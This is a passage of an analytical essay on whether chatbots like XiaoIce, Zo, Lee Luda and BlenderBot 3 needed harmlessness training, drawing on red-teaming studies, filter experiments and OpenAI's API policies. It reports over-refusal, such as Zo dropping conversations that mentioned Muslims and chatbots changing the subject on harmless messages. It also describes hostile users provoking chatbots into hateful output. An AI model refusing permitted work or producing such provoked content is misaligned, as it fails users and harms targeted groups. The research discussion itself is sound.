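A ranking program then scored the candidate replies, and XiaoIce picked one at random from those above a threshold. The designers had already removed exchanges that contained inappropriate content or personal information, or that did not suit XiaoIce's character. When a user's message contained improper content, XiaoIce could give a reply written by editors, such as a suggestion to change the subject. By 2018, 70% of its replies came from its own past conversations.

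XiaoIce's designers chose its character partly to suit polite users. They examined the conversations of millions of people, marked those who swore or bullied as undesirable, and found that most of the remaining users were young women. They then made XiaoIce a sympathetic 18-year-old girl.

The ranking program loosely resembles the reward model in RLHF, since it learned from replies that people had graded from 0 to 2. However, it only chose among replies and did not change the network that wrote them. The grades measured whether a reply would keep the conversation going, which is closer to helpfulness than to harmlessness.

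These restraints did XiaoIce little harm at the time. Zhou and colleagues had judges grade replies in about 4,000 conversations. The judges thought 35% of the replies from the database were likely to end the conversation, compared with 67% of those from the neural network and 23% when the two sources were combined. Vetted old replies were therefore usually better than new ones, as well as safer, but that stopped being true as language models improved. A database of old replies also can't summarise a new document or correct a user's computer program, both of which people wanted from ChatGPT.

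XiaoIce is strong evidence that a chatbot could reach a mass market without harmlessness training. It relied on substitutes for that training, and it succeeded years before ChatGPT could have opened the market for it. But XiaoIce was a companion, so its success doesn't show that the same methods could have supported a general assistant.

China's censorship may also have helped protect XiaoIce. Vanian argued that the chatbot had learned from a heavily censored web, where the authorities would probably have shut down anyone who tried to corrupt it. Neff and Nagy point out that the Chinese networks were less public than Twitter, and conclude that similar code behaved very differently in a different setting. They can't say which difference mattered, because the law, the users, the training data and the visibility of the replies all differed at once. Japan's web is not censored like China's, yet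 BuzzFeed News reported in 2016 that Microsoft had released a similar chatbot there, Rinna, without comparable trouble. Rinna ran on the messaging app LINE, which is slight evidence that privacy may have mattered more than censorship.

XiaoIce did get into trouble by local standards. In *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics*, Lui (2016) describes it dodging questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre. When asked about toppling the Communist Party, it replied that the user would only take a screenshot of its answer. Microsoft confirmed that it filtered some topics but did not say whether these included politics.

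The filters did not catch everything. Fortune (2017) reported that XiaoBing, the version of XiaoIce on Tencent's messaging app QQ, told a user in 2017 that its "China dream", a slogan of President Xi Jinping, was to go to America. Another chatbot on QQ, BabyQ, said that it did not love the Party. According to Liu's *‘My China Dream is moving to the United States’*, Tencent removed both from the app, which had more than 800 million users. Tencent said in a statement that the services would resume "after improvements", as quoted in Radio Free Asia's *China's Tencent Takes Down Chatbot After it Criticizes the Ruling Party*. The removal was probably temporary, since Zhou and colleagues list QQ among XiaoIce's platforms the following year.

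This episode supports part of step 2, the claim that offence would have prevented a chatbot's release or led to its shutdown. A powerful company cut off XiaoIce's access to a very large audience over a few unwelcome answers. But XiaoIce was available on many other platforms and survived.

### Zo and the limits of filters

Microsoft released Tay's successor, Zo, in December 2016, less than nine months after the scandal. IEEE Spectrum describes it as a "politically correct" version of Tay that avoided contentious subjects, including politics and religion. If a user kept raising them, Zo left the conversation with a line such as "im better than u bye". Zo stayed on social networks until 2019, about three years longer than Tay.

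Zo's filters made it refuse many harmless messages. In 2018, a Quartz reporter found that Zo would shut down at the mention of Muslims, Jews or the Middle East, whatever the user was saying about them. A user who told Zo about being bullied for being Muslim could get a dismissive reply about religion. Filters that react to words without accounting for what the user means often do this, because people who complain about abuse use many of the same words as people who commit it.

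Zo could also be offensive without using an offensive word. When researchers tested it with the statement that women exaggerate their problems at work, it replied "Heck women:(". Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, use this exchange to illustrate one of three kinds of failure:

- **The Instigator (Tay) Effect:** the chatbot itself produces harmful content.
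- **The Yea-sayer (ELIZA) Effect:** the chatbot agrees with a harmful statement or otherwise responds badly to it. The name comes from ELIZA, a chatbot of the 1960s that turned users' words back on them.
- **The Impostor Effect:** the chatbot gives unsafe advice when somebody's safety depends on it. In one example, a user asked Apple's assistant Siri how much they could drink while taking the painkiller OxyContin. Siri set an alarm, and the user took this to mean that drinking was fine until it went off.

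The Instigator Effect is named after Tay, but only Tay's unprompted replies clearly fit it. When Tay repeated slogans on command, it was echoing a user's harmful words, which is closer to the Yea-sayer Effect.

The distinction matters for step 3, the claim that no substitute would have sufficed. Dinan and colleagues thought that better data and modelling choices might cure the Instigator Effect, but that the other two effects required a chatbot to recognise what was going on in the conversation. A reply such as "I agree with you!" passes any filter that checks only the reply, even when it answers an abusive message. They cite an estimate that between 5% and 30% of what users say to chatbots is abusive. A filter that checked the whole conversation would do better, and later experiments tested such filters.

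Zo therefore shows that crude filters could keep a chatbot online, but with a narrower range of conversation than most people would accept from an assistant. There is no comparable evidence that Zo attracted an audience like XiaoIce's. Its filters may have put users off, or users may have found it dull for other reasons.

### Lee Luda, BlenderBot 3 and Galactica

In December 2020, the South Korean company Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, on Facebook Messenger. It attracted about 750,000 users in under three weeks. Scatter Lab had blocked certain words and expressions in advance, but users soon published its hateful replies about lesbians, disabled people and others. Unlike Tay, Luda had made these remarks in private chats, which offer little protection once users share screenshots. Dinan and colleagues grouped Luda with Tay as systems that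 hostile users could provoke into unsafe replies.

Scatter Lab withdrew Luda in January 2021 after the chatbot produced hateful replies and users accused it of exposing personal information. The company had trained Luda on private messages that people had uploaded to one of its other apps, and South Korea's privacy regulator later fined the company. It is therefore unclear whether the hateful replies alone would have forced the withdrawal. Scatter Lab formally relaunched Luda in October 2022, after a delay of about 21 months, with a new model and a classifier to detect abusive conversations. It would have needed some of that time to deal with the privacy problem even without the hateful replies.

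Meta released BlenderBot 3 in August 2022 as a public research demonstration for adults in the United States. It had more safeguards than Tay. Meta had trained it partly on conversations in which a speaker responds gracefully to criticism of an offensive remark, and it changed the subject when its safety classifiers detected a problem. Users had to acknowledge that it might say untrue or offensive things. Within days, it was repeating anti-Semitic conspiracy theories and telling people that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election. Meta kept it online, arguing that public demonstrations were necessary for research, and reported that users had flagged only 0.11% of its replies as inappropriate. Users don't flag everything that offends them, so the true rate was probably higher. The warnings and the research label probably made the scandal less damaging to Meta.

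Galactica, which Meta released on 15 November 2022, was a language model for scientists and not really a chatbot. It was designed to summarise papers, write encyclopaedia articles and answer technical questions. Meta had trained it on selected scientific text, blocked some queries and warned users that its output could be unreliable. Scientists quickly showed that it produced fluent nonsense and invented references, sometimes attributing them to real researchers. They also complained that it refused to write about subjects such as racism and queer theory. Meta took down the public demonstration after three days, although the model itself remained available. Galactica's main fault was inaccuracy, which harmlessness training would not have fixed. ChatGPT, released less than two weeks after the demonstration was taken down, also invented references but remained online.

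### Comparing the cases

| System | Main restraints | Main failure | Audience | Owner | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay (2016) | Filters for vulgarity and some topics | Racist and sexist tweets, many of them repeated on command | The public on Twitter | Microsoft | Offline after 16 hours |
| XiaoIce (from 2014) | Vetted replies, filters and replies by editors | Politically unwelcome answers | Users of Chinese social networks, and later of apps abroad | Microsoft | Removed from QQ in 2017, but continued elsewhere |
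| Zo (2016) | Strict avoidance of contentious topics | Over-refusals, and some agreement with prejudice | Users of social networks and messaging apps | Microsoft | Online until 2019 |
| Lee Luda (2020) | Blocked words and expressions | Hateful replies and misuse of private messages | Private chats on Facebook Messenger | Scatter Lab | Withdrawn in January 2021, relaunched in 2022 |
| BlenderBot 3 (2022) | Safety training, classifiers and warnings | Conspiracy theories and offensive remarks | Adults in the United States | Meta | Stayed online after the scandal |
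| Galactica (2022) | Selected training text, blocked queries and warnings | False science and invented references | Scientists and the curious public | Meta | Demonstration offline after three days |

Meta kept BlenderBot 3 online in August despite its offensive remarks but withdrew Galactica in November over its scientific errors, so the size of the owner does not explain which systems were withdrawn. A possible explanation is that people judge a system by what its maker promises. Meta presented BlenderBot 3 as an experiment and warned that it might make offensive remarks, whereas it offered Galactica as a tool to help with science. Meta may also have had other reasons, and two decisions are not enough to establish a rule.

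BlenderBot 3 also shows that companies don't always readily abandon a weak chatbot after a scandal. Meta defended it even though it was much less useful than ChatGPT. Microsoft kept making chatbots after Tay, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later credited Tay with a great influence on the company's approach to AI, according to Wikipedia. Scandals seem to have ended particular releases more often than they kept companies out of the business. The weakest version of the claim is that harmlessness training only made mass-market chatbots arrive sooner. For that version, the gaps of nine months before Zo and 21 months before Luda's return are rough examples of how long a setback could last.

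None of the six systems shows what would have happened to a good general assistant without restraints, because all six had some restraints and were weaker assistants than ChatGPT. They therefore leave open whether an owner would have stood by a more useful chatbot.

Six cases is a small sample, and most are famous because something went wrong. Such comparisons rarely include chatbots that caused no scandal or that nobody noticed. NDTV recalls Bot or Not?, a 2014 game by the developer Anthony Garvan in which the computer player learned from conversations and went wrong after the game became popular on Reddit. Exploring Possibility Space quotes another developer whose chatbot became racist within a day or two of its launch, apparently because of one vitriolic user. The developer was curious and left it running, and reported some months later that it had become less racist, though it still occasionally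 said something offensive. A hobbyist could wait and see, which fits the narrower version of the claim, about companies with a reputation to protect.

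## Experiments on harmlessness training and its substitutes

InstructGPT was closer than Tay or Tay's successors to a capable general assistant with few restraints. OpenAI trained it mainly to be helpful, so its results give some idea of how much people valued helpfulness alone. In other experiments between 2020 and 2022, researchers added harmlessness training or tried to do without it. Their results are evidence of which methods a company could have used when ChatGPT came out.

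### Helpfulness with little harmlessness training

Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on prompts from OpenAI's customers. They compared unmodified GPT-3, GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt, a supervised fine-tuned version, and the full InstructGPT. Workers preferred each to the one before. InstructGPT beat the supervised version about 73% of the time. That is a larger margin than we would expect if Christiano was right that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF. However, a win rate measures how often people prefer a reply, not how much better they think it is.

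Toxicity improved much less than preference did. Human ratings of continuations of 1,729 sentence openings confirmed that InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when told to be respectful. The supervised version was the least toxic, but raters also liked its continuations least and thought they followed least well from the openings. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it often wrote very short or broken text, so a model can apparently score well on toxicity by writing very little.

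The preference figures measure more than helpfulness, because OpenAI told the workers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. But harmful content can't have decided many of the comparisons. Workers also marked any reply that contained sexual or violent content, denigrated a protected group or gave harmful advice, and such replies were too rare to reveal a significant difference between the models. Most of InstructGPT's appeal must have come from other qualities, which counts against step 4, the claim that the benefit came from harmlessness rather than helpfulness.

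The same finding is some evidence against step 1, the claim that an unrestrained chatbot would have offended visibly and often, because InstructGPT seldom offended on ordinary prompts. But OpenAI had admitted most of these customers from a waiting list, and only about 8% of their prompts were chat. They had little reason to provoke the model, unlike some of the people who later used ChatGPT.

### Adding harmlessness

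Bai and colleagues came closest to the experiment needed for step 4, training some chatbots for helpfulness alone and others for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The chatbots with both kinds of training were harder to provoke but still very helpful. In one test, workers compared the chatbots' replies with those of professional writers Anthropic had hired to compose nearly ideal conversations. The workers preferred the chatbot with both kinds of training to the writers 56% of the time, and the helpfulness-only chatbot to the writers 51% of the time. The gap is small, the writers' prompts were easy, and the result conflicts with the paper's other rankings of the two chatbots. At most, the result suggests that harmlessness training did little to reduce helpfulness on innocent requests.

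Bai and colleagues measured the conflict between the two aims more precisely in their reward models. In one experiment they trained each model to reduce the quantity

L_total = L_helpfulness + λ · L_harmlessness,

where each L measures the model's errors in predicting people's choices of one kind, and λ sets how heavily the harmlessness errors count. Raising λ from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. The conflict was therefore mildest in the largest models, which were also the likeliest to end up in a mass-market product.

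In finished chatbots, the conflict appeared as over-refusal and excessive caution. Some early versions told users to seek therapy or other professional help whenever they expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues blamed this partly on how they had collected their data. Workers had picked the more harmful of two replies, so the data taught the chatbot what to avoid but contained few examples of very good answers to hostile requests. A flat refusal scored close to the maximum and was easy to learn. The researchers wanted a "hostage negotiator", a chatbot that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. They partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, so at least some over-refusal came from a flaw in the method that a company could correct.

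A company could train an assistant to be helpful first and add harmlessness training later. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) started with assistants trained only for helpfulness, then made them harmless using feedback from a model instead of people. In large models, training for both goals did not reduce capability. Models with 13 billion parameters or more did better on most standard tests after RLHF, while small ones did worse.

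These experiments support the view that helpfulness training made chatbots attractive and harmlessness training made them harder to abuse. They can't settle whether a chatbot for the public needed harmlessness training, because they relied on paid workers comparing replies in private and so didn't test whether harmful replies would lead to critical news stories or cancelled contracts.

### Four kinds of chatbot under hostile questioning

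A company's reputation depends more on how its chatbot responds to people trying to embarrass the company than on how it treats polite users. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid 324 American workers to try to make Anthropic's chatbots say offensive or harmful things. The workers made 38,961 attempts, usually in conversations of one to four turns. There were four kinds of chatbot, each in three sizes of up to 52 billion parameters, and the workers did not know which kind they were talking to.

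| Kind of chatbot | How it worked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A base model that had seen one example conversation in its prompt | The baseline |
| Prompted | The same model with 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | No harder to provoke than the plain model |
| Best of 16 | The prompted model wrote 16 replies, and a reward model picked the two least harmful to show the worker | Hardest to provoke, but often evasive |
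| RLHF | Reinforcement learning trained the prompted model to score well with the same reward model | Less harmful as it grew, and equal to best of 16 at the largest size, according to the reward model |

The workers considered about 35% of their attempts successful. About 70% of the attempts were against plain or prompted chatbots, so the 35% figure mainly describes models without harmlessness training. It is also imprecise, because people disagreed about what counted as success. When reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations again, their agreement with each other and with the original worker was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

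The evidence for RLHF is weaker than the table suggests. The chatbot had been trained to score well on the same reward model that scored its replies, so its good scores partly reflect that training. The workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size. All the restrained chatbots still produced some harmful replies, and in informal testing Anthropic's staff found weaknesses that the hired workers had missed.

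The failure of prompting was more surprising. Earlier research had found that examples of a well-behaved assistant made large models less toxic, but it tested the models on ready-made sentence openings. Ganguli and colleagues suspect that these were less hostile than what a person trying to cause trouble would write. If so, the earlier benchmark overstated how well prompting restrains a model, and the result supports Gwern's warning that ordinary benchmarks can miss large differences in how models withstand abuse.

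Best of 16 is important for step 3, the claim that no substitute for harmlessness training would have sufficed, because it did at least as well as RLHF and works more like a filter than like training. It chooses among a chatbot's replies and leaves the chatbot unchanged. But it needs a reward model trained on people's judgements of harm, so a company using it would still have had to collect those judgements, though it could have skipped the reinforcement learning. The company would also have had to generate 16 replies for every one it used, a heavy expense for a free product with millions of users. RLHF requires more computing during training but only one reply per question afterwards.

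The data were cheap by the standards of large AI companies. Ganguli and colleagues estimated that the workers' pay came to at least $60,000 and that engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. They also found that attempts to get advice about violence seemed to succeed more often than attempts to elicit offensive language. Tay's kind of failure may therefore have been one of the harder ones to reproduce, even though most of the chatbots in these conversations had no harmlessness training.

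### Written instructions

The simplest substitute is to tell the model how to behave. *UniDetox* (2025) tested a safety instruction on three openly available base models, OPT-6.7B, Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B. The instruction reduced toxicity slightly in OPT-6.7B, did not reduce it effectively in the other two, and made the output much less varied. Using detoxifying text derived from GPT-2 worked better on all three.

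Telling InstructGPT to be polite worked, so a company could have combined helpfulness training with a standing instruction of this kind. But InstructGPT also obeyed users who asked for toxic text, so in 2022 a written instruction would have helped with well-meaning users but given little protection against others.

### Filters that read the conversation

Filters had improved a great deal since Zo. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) tested several at Facebook on a version of BlenderBot, a predecessor of BlenderBot 3, which the company released in 2022. Each filter was a classifier that checked both the user's message and the chatbot's draft reply. If it detected a problem, the chatbot changed the subject to a harmless topic chosen at random from a list of 1,087.

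To train their best filter, Xu and colleagues collected 5,784 conversations in which workers tried to goad chatbots into unsafe replies. This filter could use the preceding messages to classify each new one, which the crude filters of Zo's time could not do. A version given only single messages did nearly as well, so the hostile examples probably contributed more than the context.

The researchers then had each system reply to 180 other hostile conversations and asked three people to judge the replies. Without a filter, BlenderBot gave an acceptable reply 55% of the time. An older filter raised this to 78.2%, a new one to 87.2%, and the filter trained on hostile conversations to 94.4%. People who read ordinary conversations with the chatbots showed no significant preference for the unfiltered version when asked which they would rather talk to for a long time.

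The best filter cut the failure rate eightfold, from 45% to 5.6%. If attempts were independent, a reporter who made ten would almost certainly get an unacceptable reply from the unfiltered chatbot and would have about a 44% chance of getting one from the filtered version. That is a big improvement but not enough to prevent embarrassing stories. BlenderBot 3 had similar safeguards and still caused a scandal.

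Banning words did much less. An automatic classifier flagged 10% of BlenderBot's replies to messages from the web forum Reddit. Banning one list of words lowered this to 9.1%, and banning another lowered it to 7.9%.

Bai and colleagues tried a filter that needed no examples of harm. They recorded a model's internal activity as it read ordinary requests for help, and then measured how far a new request departed from that pattern. The basic measure is

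(*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ),

where *x* is the list of numbers that describes the model's activity on the new request, μ is the average over the ordinary requests, and Σ describes how the numbers vary together. A large result means that the request is unusual. A refined version gave a harmful request a higher score than a harmless one about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With just ten harmful examples to learn from, a related method reached 94%. These figures measure how well the filter ranks requests. They don't reveal how many innocent users it would block, which depends on where the company sets the threshold.

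A company in 2022 could have used a filter trained on hostile conversations, since Facebook had published the method and the data two years earlier. The main uncertainty is how well it would have worked on a general assistant. BlenderBot was built for casual conversation, where an abrupt change of subject does little damage. But if someone asks an assistant to summarize a report on a massacre and it changes the subject, they get no help. Step 3 most needs a comparison of a capable assistant that has helpfulness training and a good filter with the same assistant after harmlessness training. Xu and colleagues did not have such an assistant, and Ganguli and colleagues did not include a helpful-only model among the four they tested.

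### Cleaner training data and its side effects

Another approach is to keep toxic text out of the training data. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on web text, then trained it again on cleaner selections of the same text (*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, 2021). They also tested an output filter that gave the model up to four tries to produce a continuation with a very low toxicity score. The figures below give the chance that Perspective API rated at least one of 25 continuations toxic.

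| Restraint | Toxic openings | Harmless openings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 44% |
| Training only on the cleanest 22% of documents | 41% | 17% |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% |
| Both | 8% | 1% |

Human raters agreed that these methods reduced toxicity. The output filter was the better of the two, and raters noticed little difference in how grammatical or comprehensible the restrained models were. But discarding 78% of the documents made the model about as bad at predicting text as a model less than a third its size. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of completing passages, dropped from 50.1% to 34.9%. An AI company competing on ability would have been reluctant to accept that loss.

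Training on clean data also leaves a model unprepared for abusive conversations. Xu and colleagues warn that a chatbot that has never seen abuse may copy it from a user. This is a particular problem for a public chatbot, because its maker can filter the training data but can't control what users type.

Both approaches can harm the people they are meant to protect. Welbl and colleagues' original model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but the models trained on cleaner data were worse at text about women. Their predictions also worsened more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in a dialect associated with white Americans. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) also found that detoxified models wrote worse text in response to African-American English. A company that relied on these methods could have replaced one scandal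 with another, as Microsoft did when Zo shut down conversations that mentioned Muslims.

The usual measure of how well a model predicts text can hide this kind of damage in an output filter. Welbl and colleagues proved that if a filter accepts at least a share ε of the model's outputs, it can't raise the average prediction error per word piece by more than

−ln(ε) / *n*

for a text of *n* word pieces. Suppose a filter accepts only 1% of outputs and the text has 100 word pieces. The error then rises by at most 0.046, which is tiny beside the original model's error of about 2.4. A filter that blocked everything about actresses could still look almost harmless on this measure, so a company would have to check directly which subjects its filter suppresses.

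### Toxicity scores and reputational risk

Companies that deploy chatbots want to avoid embarrassment, but most of this research measured toxicity. *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space* (2022), which appeared a month before ChatGPT, described inappropriate output as one of the main obstacles to using language models as conversational agents. It evaluated its method by toxicity scores on the sentence openings that Gehman and colleagues had collected. Lower scores would remove that obstacle only if they meant fewer scandals, and there are several reasons to doubt that they do.

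A Perspective API score is a probability, not a measure of severity. A score of 0.7 means that the classifier is more confident than at 0.5, not that the text is worse. A mild but unmistakable insult can therefore score higher than a subtle and much more damaging one, and a politely worded plan for robbing a bank may score very low.

The score also becomes less reliable as models improve. Welbl and colleagues asked people to rate continuations that had scored above 0.75, and after strong detoxification, most were false alarms. About 30% of the most heavily detoxified model's continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Perspective API's classifier was trained on website comments, and scoring a model's output is outside its intended use. It could even flag a harmless word that the test had cut off partway through. Lowering the score further may remove harmless text about minorities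 without preventing any real offence.

Scores on everyday prompts can be especially misleading about how a chatbot will respond to hostile users. On friendly conversations between paid workers, an automatic classifier flagged 1.8% of BlenderBot's replies, compared with 3.9% of people's replies. But when Xu and colleagues tested BlenderBot on hostile conversations, people judged 45% of its replies unacceptable. The two figures for BlenderBot come from different judges as well as different prompts, but the gap is too large to ignore.

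Finally, a single bad reply can become a newspaper story if somebody publishes it. The damage depends on whom the reply insults, whose product wrote it and whether other people can get the same result, and a classifier measures none of these. When Ganguli and colleagues considered publishing their data, one drawback they listed was that people could pick out nasty examples and cause Anthropic bad press, even though the company had taken precautions. The lower toxicity that Welbl and colleagues achieved is therefore good evidence that substitutes could make a model more polite in 2022, but poor evidence about whether they could have kept a chatbot from being withdrawn after bad press, as Tay was.

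### Supervised training on chosen answers

Xu and colleagues also tried to make BlenderBot harmless by supervised fine-tuning. They ran a safety classifier on its training conversations, and wherever the classifier flagged the last message or the reply, they replaced the reply with a change of subject. They then trained the model on the altered conversations. They called this "baked-in" safety because the finished chatbot needed no separate filter.

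An automatic classifier flagged only 0.9% of this chatbot's replies to Reddit messages, down from 10% for the original. However, the chatbot changed the subject in response to 66% of those messages, compared with only 0.2% of the time in friendly conversations. Many of the Reddit messages must have been harmless, since the classifier flagged only about 17% of the replies people had written to them. Supervised training thus led to much the same over-refusal that Anthropic saw with RLHF. Xu and colleagues report that the method made chatbots safer than existing ones without making them less engaging, but they recommended the filter trained on hostile conversations for its strong resistance to attack.

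Replies written specifically for sensitive questions can be more useful than a change of subject. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) at OpenAI further trained models on a small set of carefully written answers. The project's sensitive questions included "Are people with mental illness crazy?" and whether two men should be allowed to marry. The project instructed writers of "encyclopedic" answers to produce 100 to 400 words of accurate prose, without anecdotes or feelings. According to Ouyang and colleagues, the training made models follow the intended values better when answering questions.

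This method supplied examples of good replies to awkward questions, which Bai and colleagues' comparisons lacked. A company could have used it in 2022 to prepare a chatbot for the subjects most likely to cause trouble. It needed little data but a lot of skilled work. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) points out that the process takes a lot of labour, time and money, and that the results depend on the values of the people who write and evaluate the answers. Improving a chatbot's answers to sincere questions also does not guarantee that it will behave well with users who want it to fail.

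Google's chatbot LaMDA combined supervised training with a filter. According to Bai and colleagues, workers rated its replies one at a time instead of comparing them, and the model learned from these ratings both to write replies and to assess them. *LaMDA* (2022) reports encouraging progress from "relatively modest amounts of fine-tuning data". The developers could also adjust the safety threshold for replies without retraining the model, so in principle they could have set a stricter one for a children's product than for a research tool. They did not examine whether the training made the model less capable in other ways.

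LaMDA is useful evidence in the argument between Habryka and Christiano about whether others would have done the same work. By January 2022, Google, a second large company, had developed its own harmlessness training without RLHF. This supports Christiano's view that the industry did not depend on one method. It doesn't show that a company could have managed without harmlessness training, because Google's method and OpenAI's use of a small set of written answers were both forms of it.

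### Better refusals and the role of filters since 2025

More recent research has mostly compared one kind of harmlessness training with another. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI changed its approach for GPT-5. Its older method trained a model to answer acceptable requests fully and refuse the rest. This works badly for questions whose answers have both innocent and harmful uses, such as how a dangerous chemical reaction works, because a request usually doesn't show who is asking.

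The newer method judges the reply instead. During reinforcement learning, a reply loses reward according to how dangerous it is and gains reward for helping the user, either directly or indirectly, such as by suggesting a safer way to reach the same goal. The model can then explain a general principle while leaving out the details someone would need to cause harm. OpenAI tested this approach in controlled experiments and by comparing GPT-5 with its earlier model o3. It found that the approach improved safety on questions with both harmless and harmful uses, made the remaining failures less severe and made the model considerably more helpful. The controlled experiments are the stronger evidence because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways.

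These results suggest that much of the conflict Bai and colleagues measured in 2022 came from treating refusal as the ideal harmless reply. The approach behind these results is close to the "hostage negotiator" they had wanted but lacked the data to train. *ALTSTEER* (2026) pursues a similar aim without further training, by adjusting the model's internal activity as it writes so that it still refuses but also explains why and offers an alternative. Neither approach was available in 2022, when a company that wanted a safe chatbot had to accept more blunt refusals.

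Trained refusals now visibly stop more harmful requests than safety filters do. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models complied fully with 17% of the requests and partially with 4%. A safety filter visibly blocked only 2%, and the model itself declined nearly all the rest. Most models justified their refusals on ethical grounds, which Li and colleagues worry may make users feel ashamed or provoked.

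Filters could be more effective than the 2% figure suggests. Li and colleagues used a programming interface, and companies may add other filters to their consumer apps. A filter on a model's replies also has little to catch if the model has already learned to refuse. To find out whether filters could replace harmlessness training, researchers would have to remove the trained refusals and count how many harmful replies the filters stopped.

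## How companies decided to release their chatbots

OpenAI sold access to a language model for more than two years before it released ChatGPT. Its rules for that earlier product are a good record of what it thought a model needed before strangers could use it. If harmlessness training was a precondition for release, we would expect OpenAI to have relaxed those rules as the training improved. OpenAI did relax them, but it mostly credited other restraints when it explained why.

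### GPT-3 behind a gate

In June 2020, OpenAI began letting selected developers build GPT-3 into their own products through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. OpenAI (2020) said it was starting with a private trial because it couldn't foresee all the consequences of the technology. It preferred to sell access rather than publish the model because sales would pay for research and because it could cut off customers who misused the API, whereas it couldn't take back a published model.

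In 2020, OpenAI had to review an application before its developer could offer it to the public. Reviewers asked what the application was for, who would use it, how open-ended it was and how the developer would deal with misuse. OpenAI considered applications especially easy to misuse if people could generate large amounts of text from any prompt. A general chatbot closely fits that description, so ChatGPT would have had trouble passing this review.

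OpenAI suggested that developers could make such an application safer by keeping a person in the loop, restricting who used it, filtering its output, limiting the length or range of topics of its output, or monitoring its use. All of these change the product around the model. Some customers could also train GPT-3 further on their own data, but OpenAI did not list this among the ways to prevent misuse.

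Some of the restraints were aimed at the wrong problem. OpenAI wrote in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that it had limited the length of outputs because it worried about long pieces of political disinformation. The limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules. OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people from misusing GPT-3 for purposes that included advertising dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. The company also admitted that it had filtered GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it might have, because it had thought of the model as an internal research project. OpenAI had therefore begun selling a poorly restrained model and relied on choosing and monitoring its customers.

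### AI Dungeon and Project December

Two disputes in 2021 show how OpenAI applied its rules. The first was over AI Dungeon, a text adventure in which players typed whatever they wanted to do and a language model continued the story. The Utah start-up Latitude had launched the game in December 2019, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). Utah Business reports that OpenAI learned some players were using GPT-3 to write what could count as child sexual abuse material. OpenAI complained to Latitude, which began testing a filter on 26 April 2021.

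The filter also caused problems. In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, the game's makers recall that the filter's first version banned players automatically, sometimes by mistake. OpenAI required the makers to have people check players' stories, which players saw as an invasion of privacy. The makers ended these checks in August 2021. By then, players had discovered unsafe material in the text used to train the game's version of the model, and the makers conceded that many players were not to blame for the offending content. This is some evidence for step 1, the claim that an unrestrained chatbot would have offended visibly and often, although careless extra training was part of the cause here.

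Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) describes the compromise that Latitude and OpenAI then reached. When a request set off OpenAI's filter, the game would send the request to one of Latitude's own models instead of blocking the player. Latitude's content rules still applied, but players would face fewer mistaken flags. OpenAI could keep its model away from material it objected to without shutting down the game.

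The second dispute was over Project December, a chat service that the game designer Jason Rohrer had built on GPT-3. Its main character was a warm and curious companion called Samantha, but users could design their own, and one man made an imitation of his dead fiancée. NDTV reports that OpenAI told Rohrer to close the project or water it down to prevent possible misuse. The company also asked him to add an automated monitoring tool. Rohrer refused, and OpenAI withdrew his access to its technology. On 1 September 2021, in a tweet reproduced by Futurism, he complained that he had never dealt with such "unimaginative, uncurious people".

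Project December supports part of step 2, the claim that offensive output would have prevented a chatbot's release or ended it. OpenAI was prepared to cut off a chatbot because of what it might do, and even a small developer with little reputation to lose depended on a more cautious supplier. But in both disputes OpenAI asked for filters and monitoring, perhaps partly because customers could add these most easily. Its demands therefore don't prove that it thought these measures would be enough for a chatbot of its own.

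### The end of the waiting list

On 18 November 2021, OpenAI opened the API to developers in all the countries it supported, and said that "safety progress" had made this possible (OpenAI, 2021). It mentioned a free content filter, reviews of applications before launch, monitoring for misuse, and the Instruct models, which were early versions of InstructGPT. Only the Instruct models involved training a model to behave differently, and OpenAI recommended them for following instructions better, which is a form of helpfulness.

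Four months later, in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, OpenAI gave a narrower explanation, that it had ended the waiting list after becoming more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse. On that account, GPT-3 reached a wider market mainly because OpenAI had better ways of policing its customers. At least for a product sold to developers, this counts against step 3, the claim that no substitute for harmlessness training would have been enough.

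Poor filtering still limited what those developers could sell. OpenAI banned adult content because its system couldn't reliably distinguish harmful uses from acceptable ones. It said it intended to allow some uses as its filters improved, so better filters could directly enlarge the market.

OpenAI's explanations may be self-serving. The company had justified the waiting list on safety grounds, so it was natural to present the end of the list as a safety achievement, whatever part revenue or competition played. By March 2022, it was also arguing that safety research in general made AI more commercially useful, which was a convenient conclusion for a company that had promised to put its mission before profit but needed a great deal of money.

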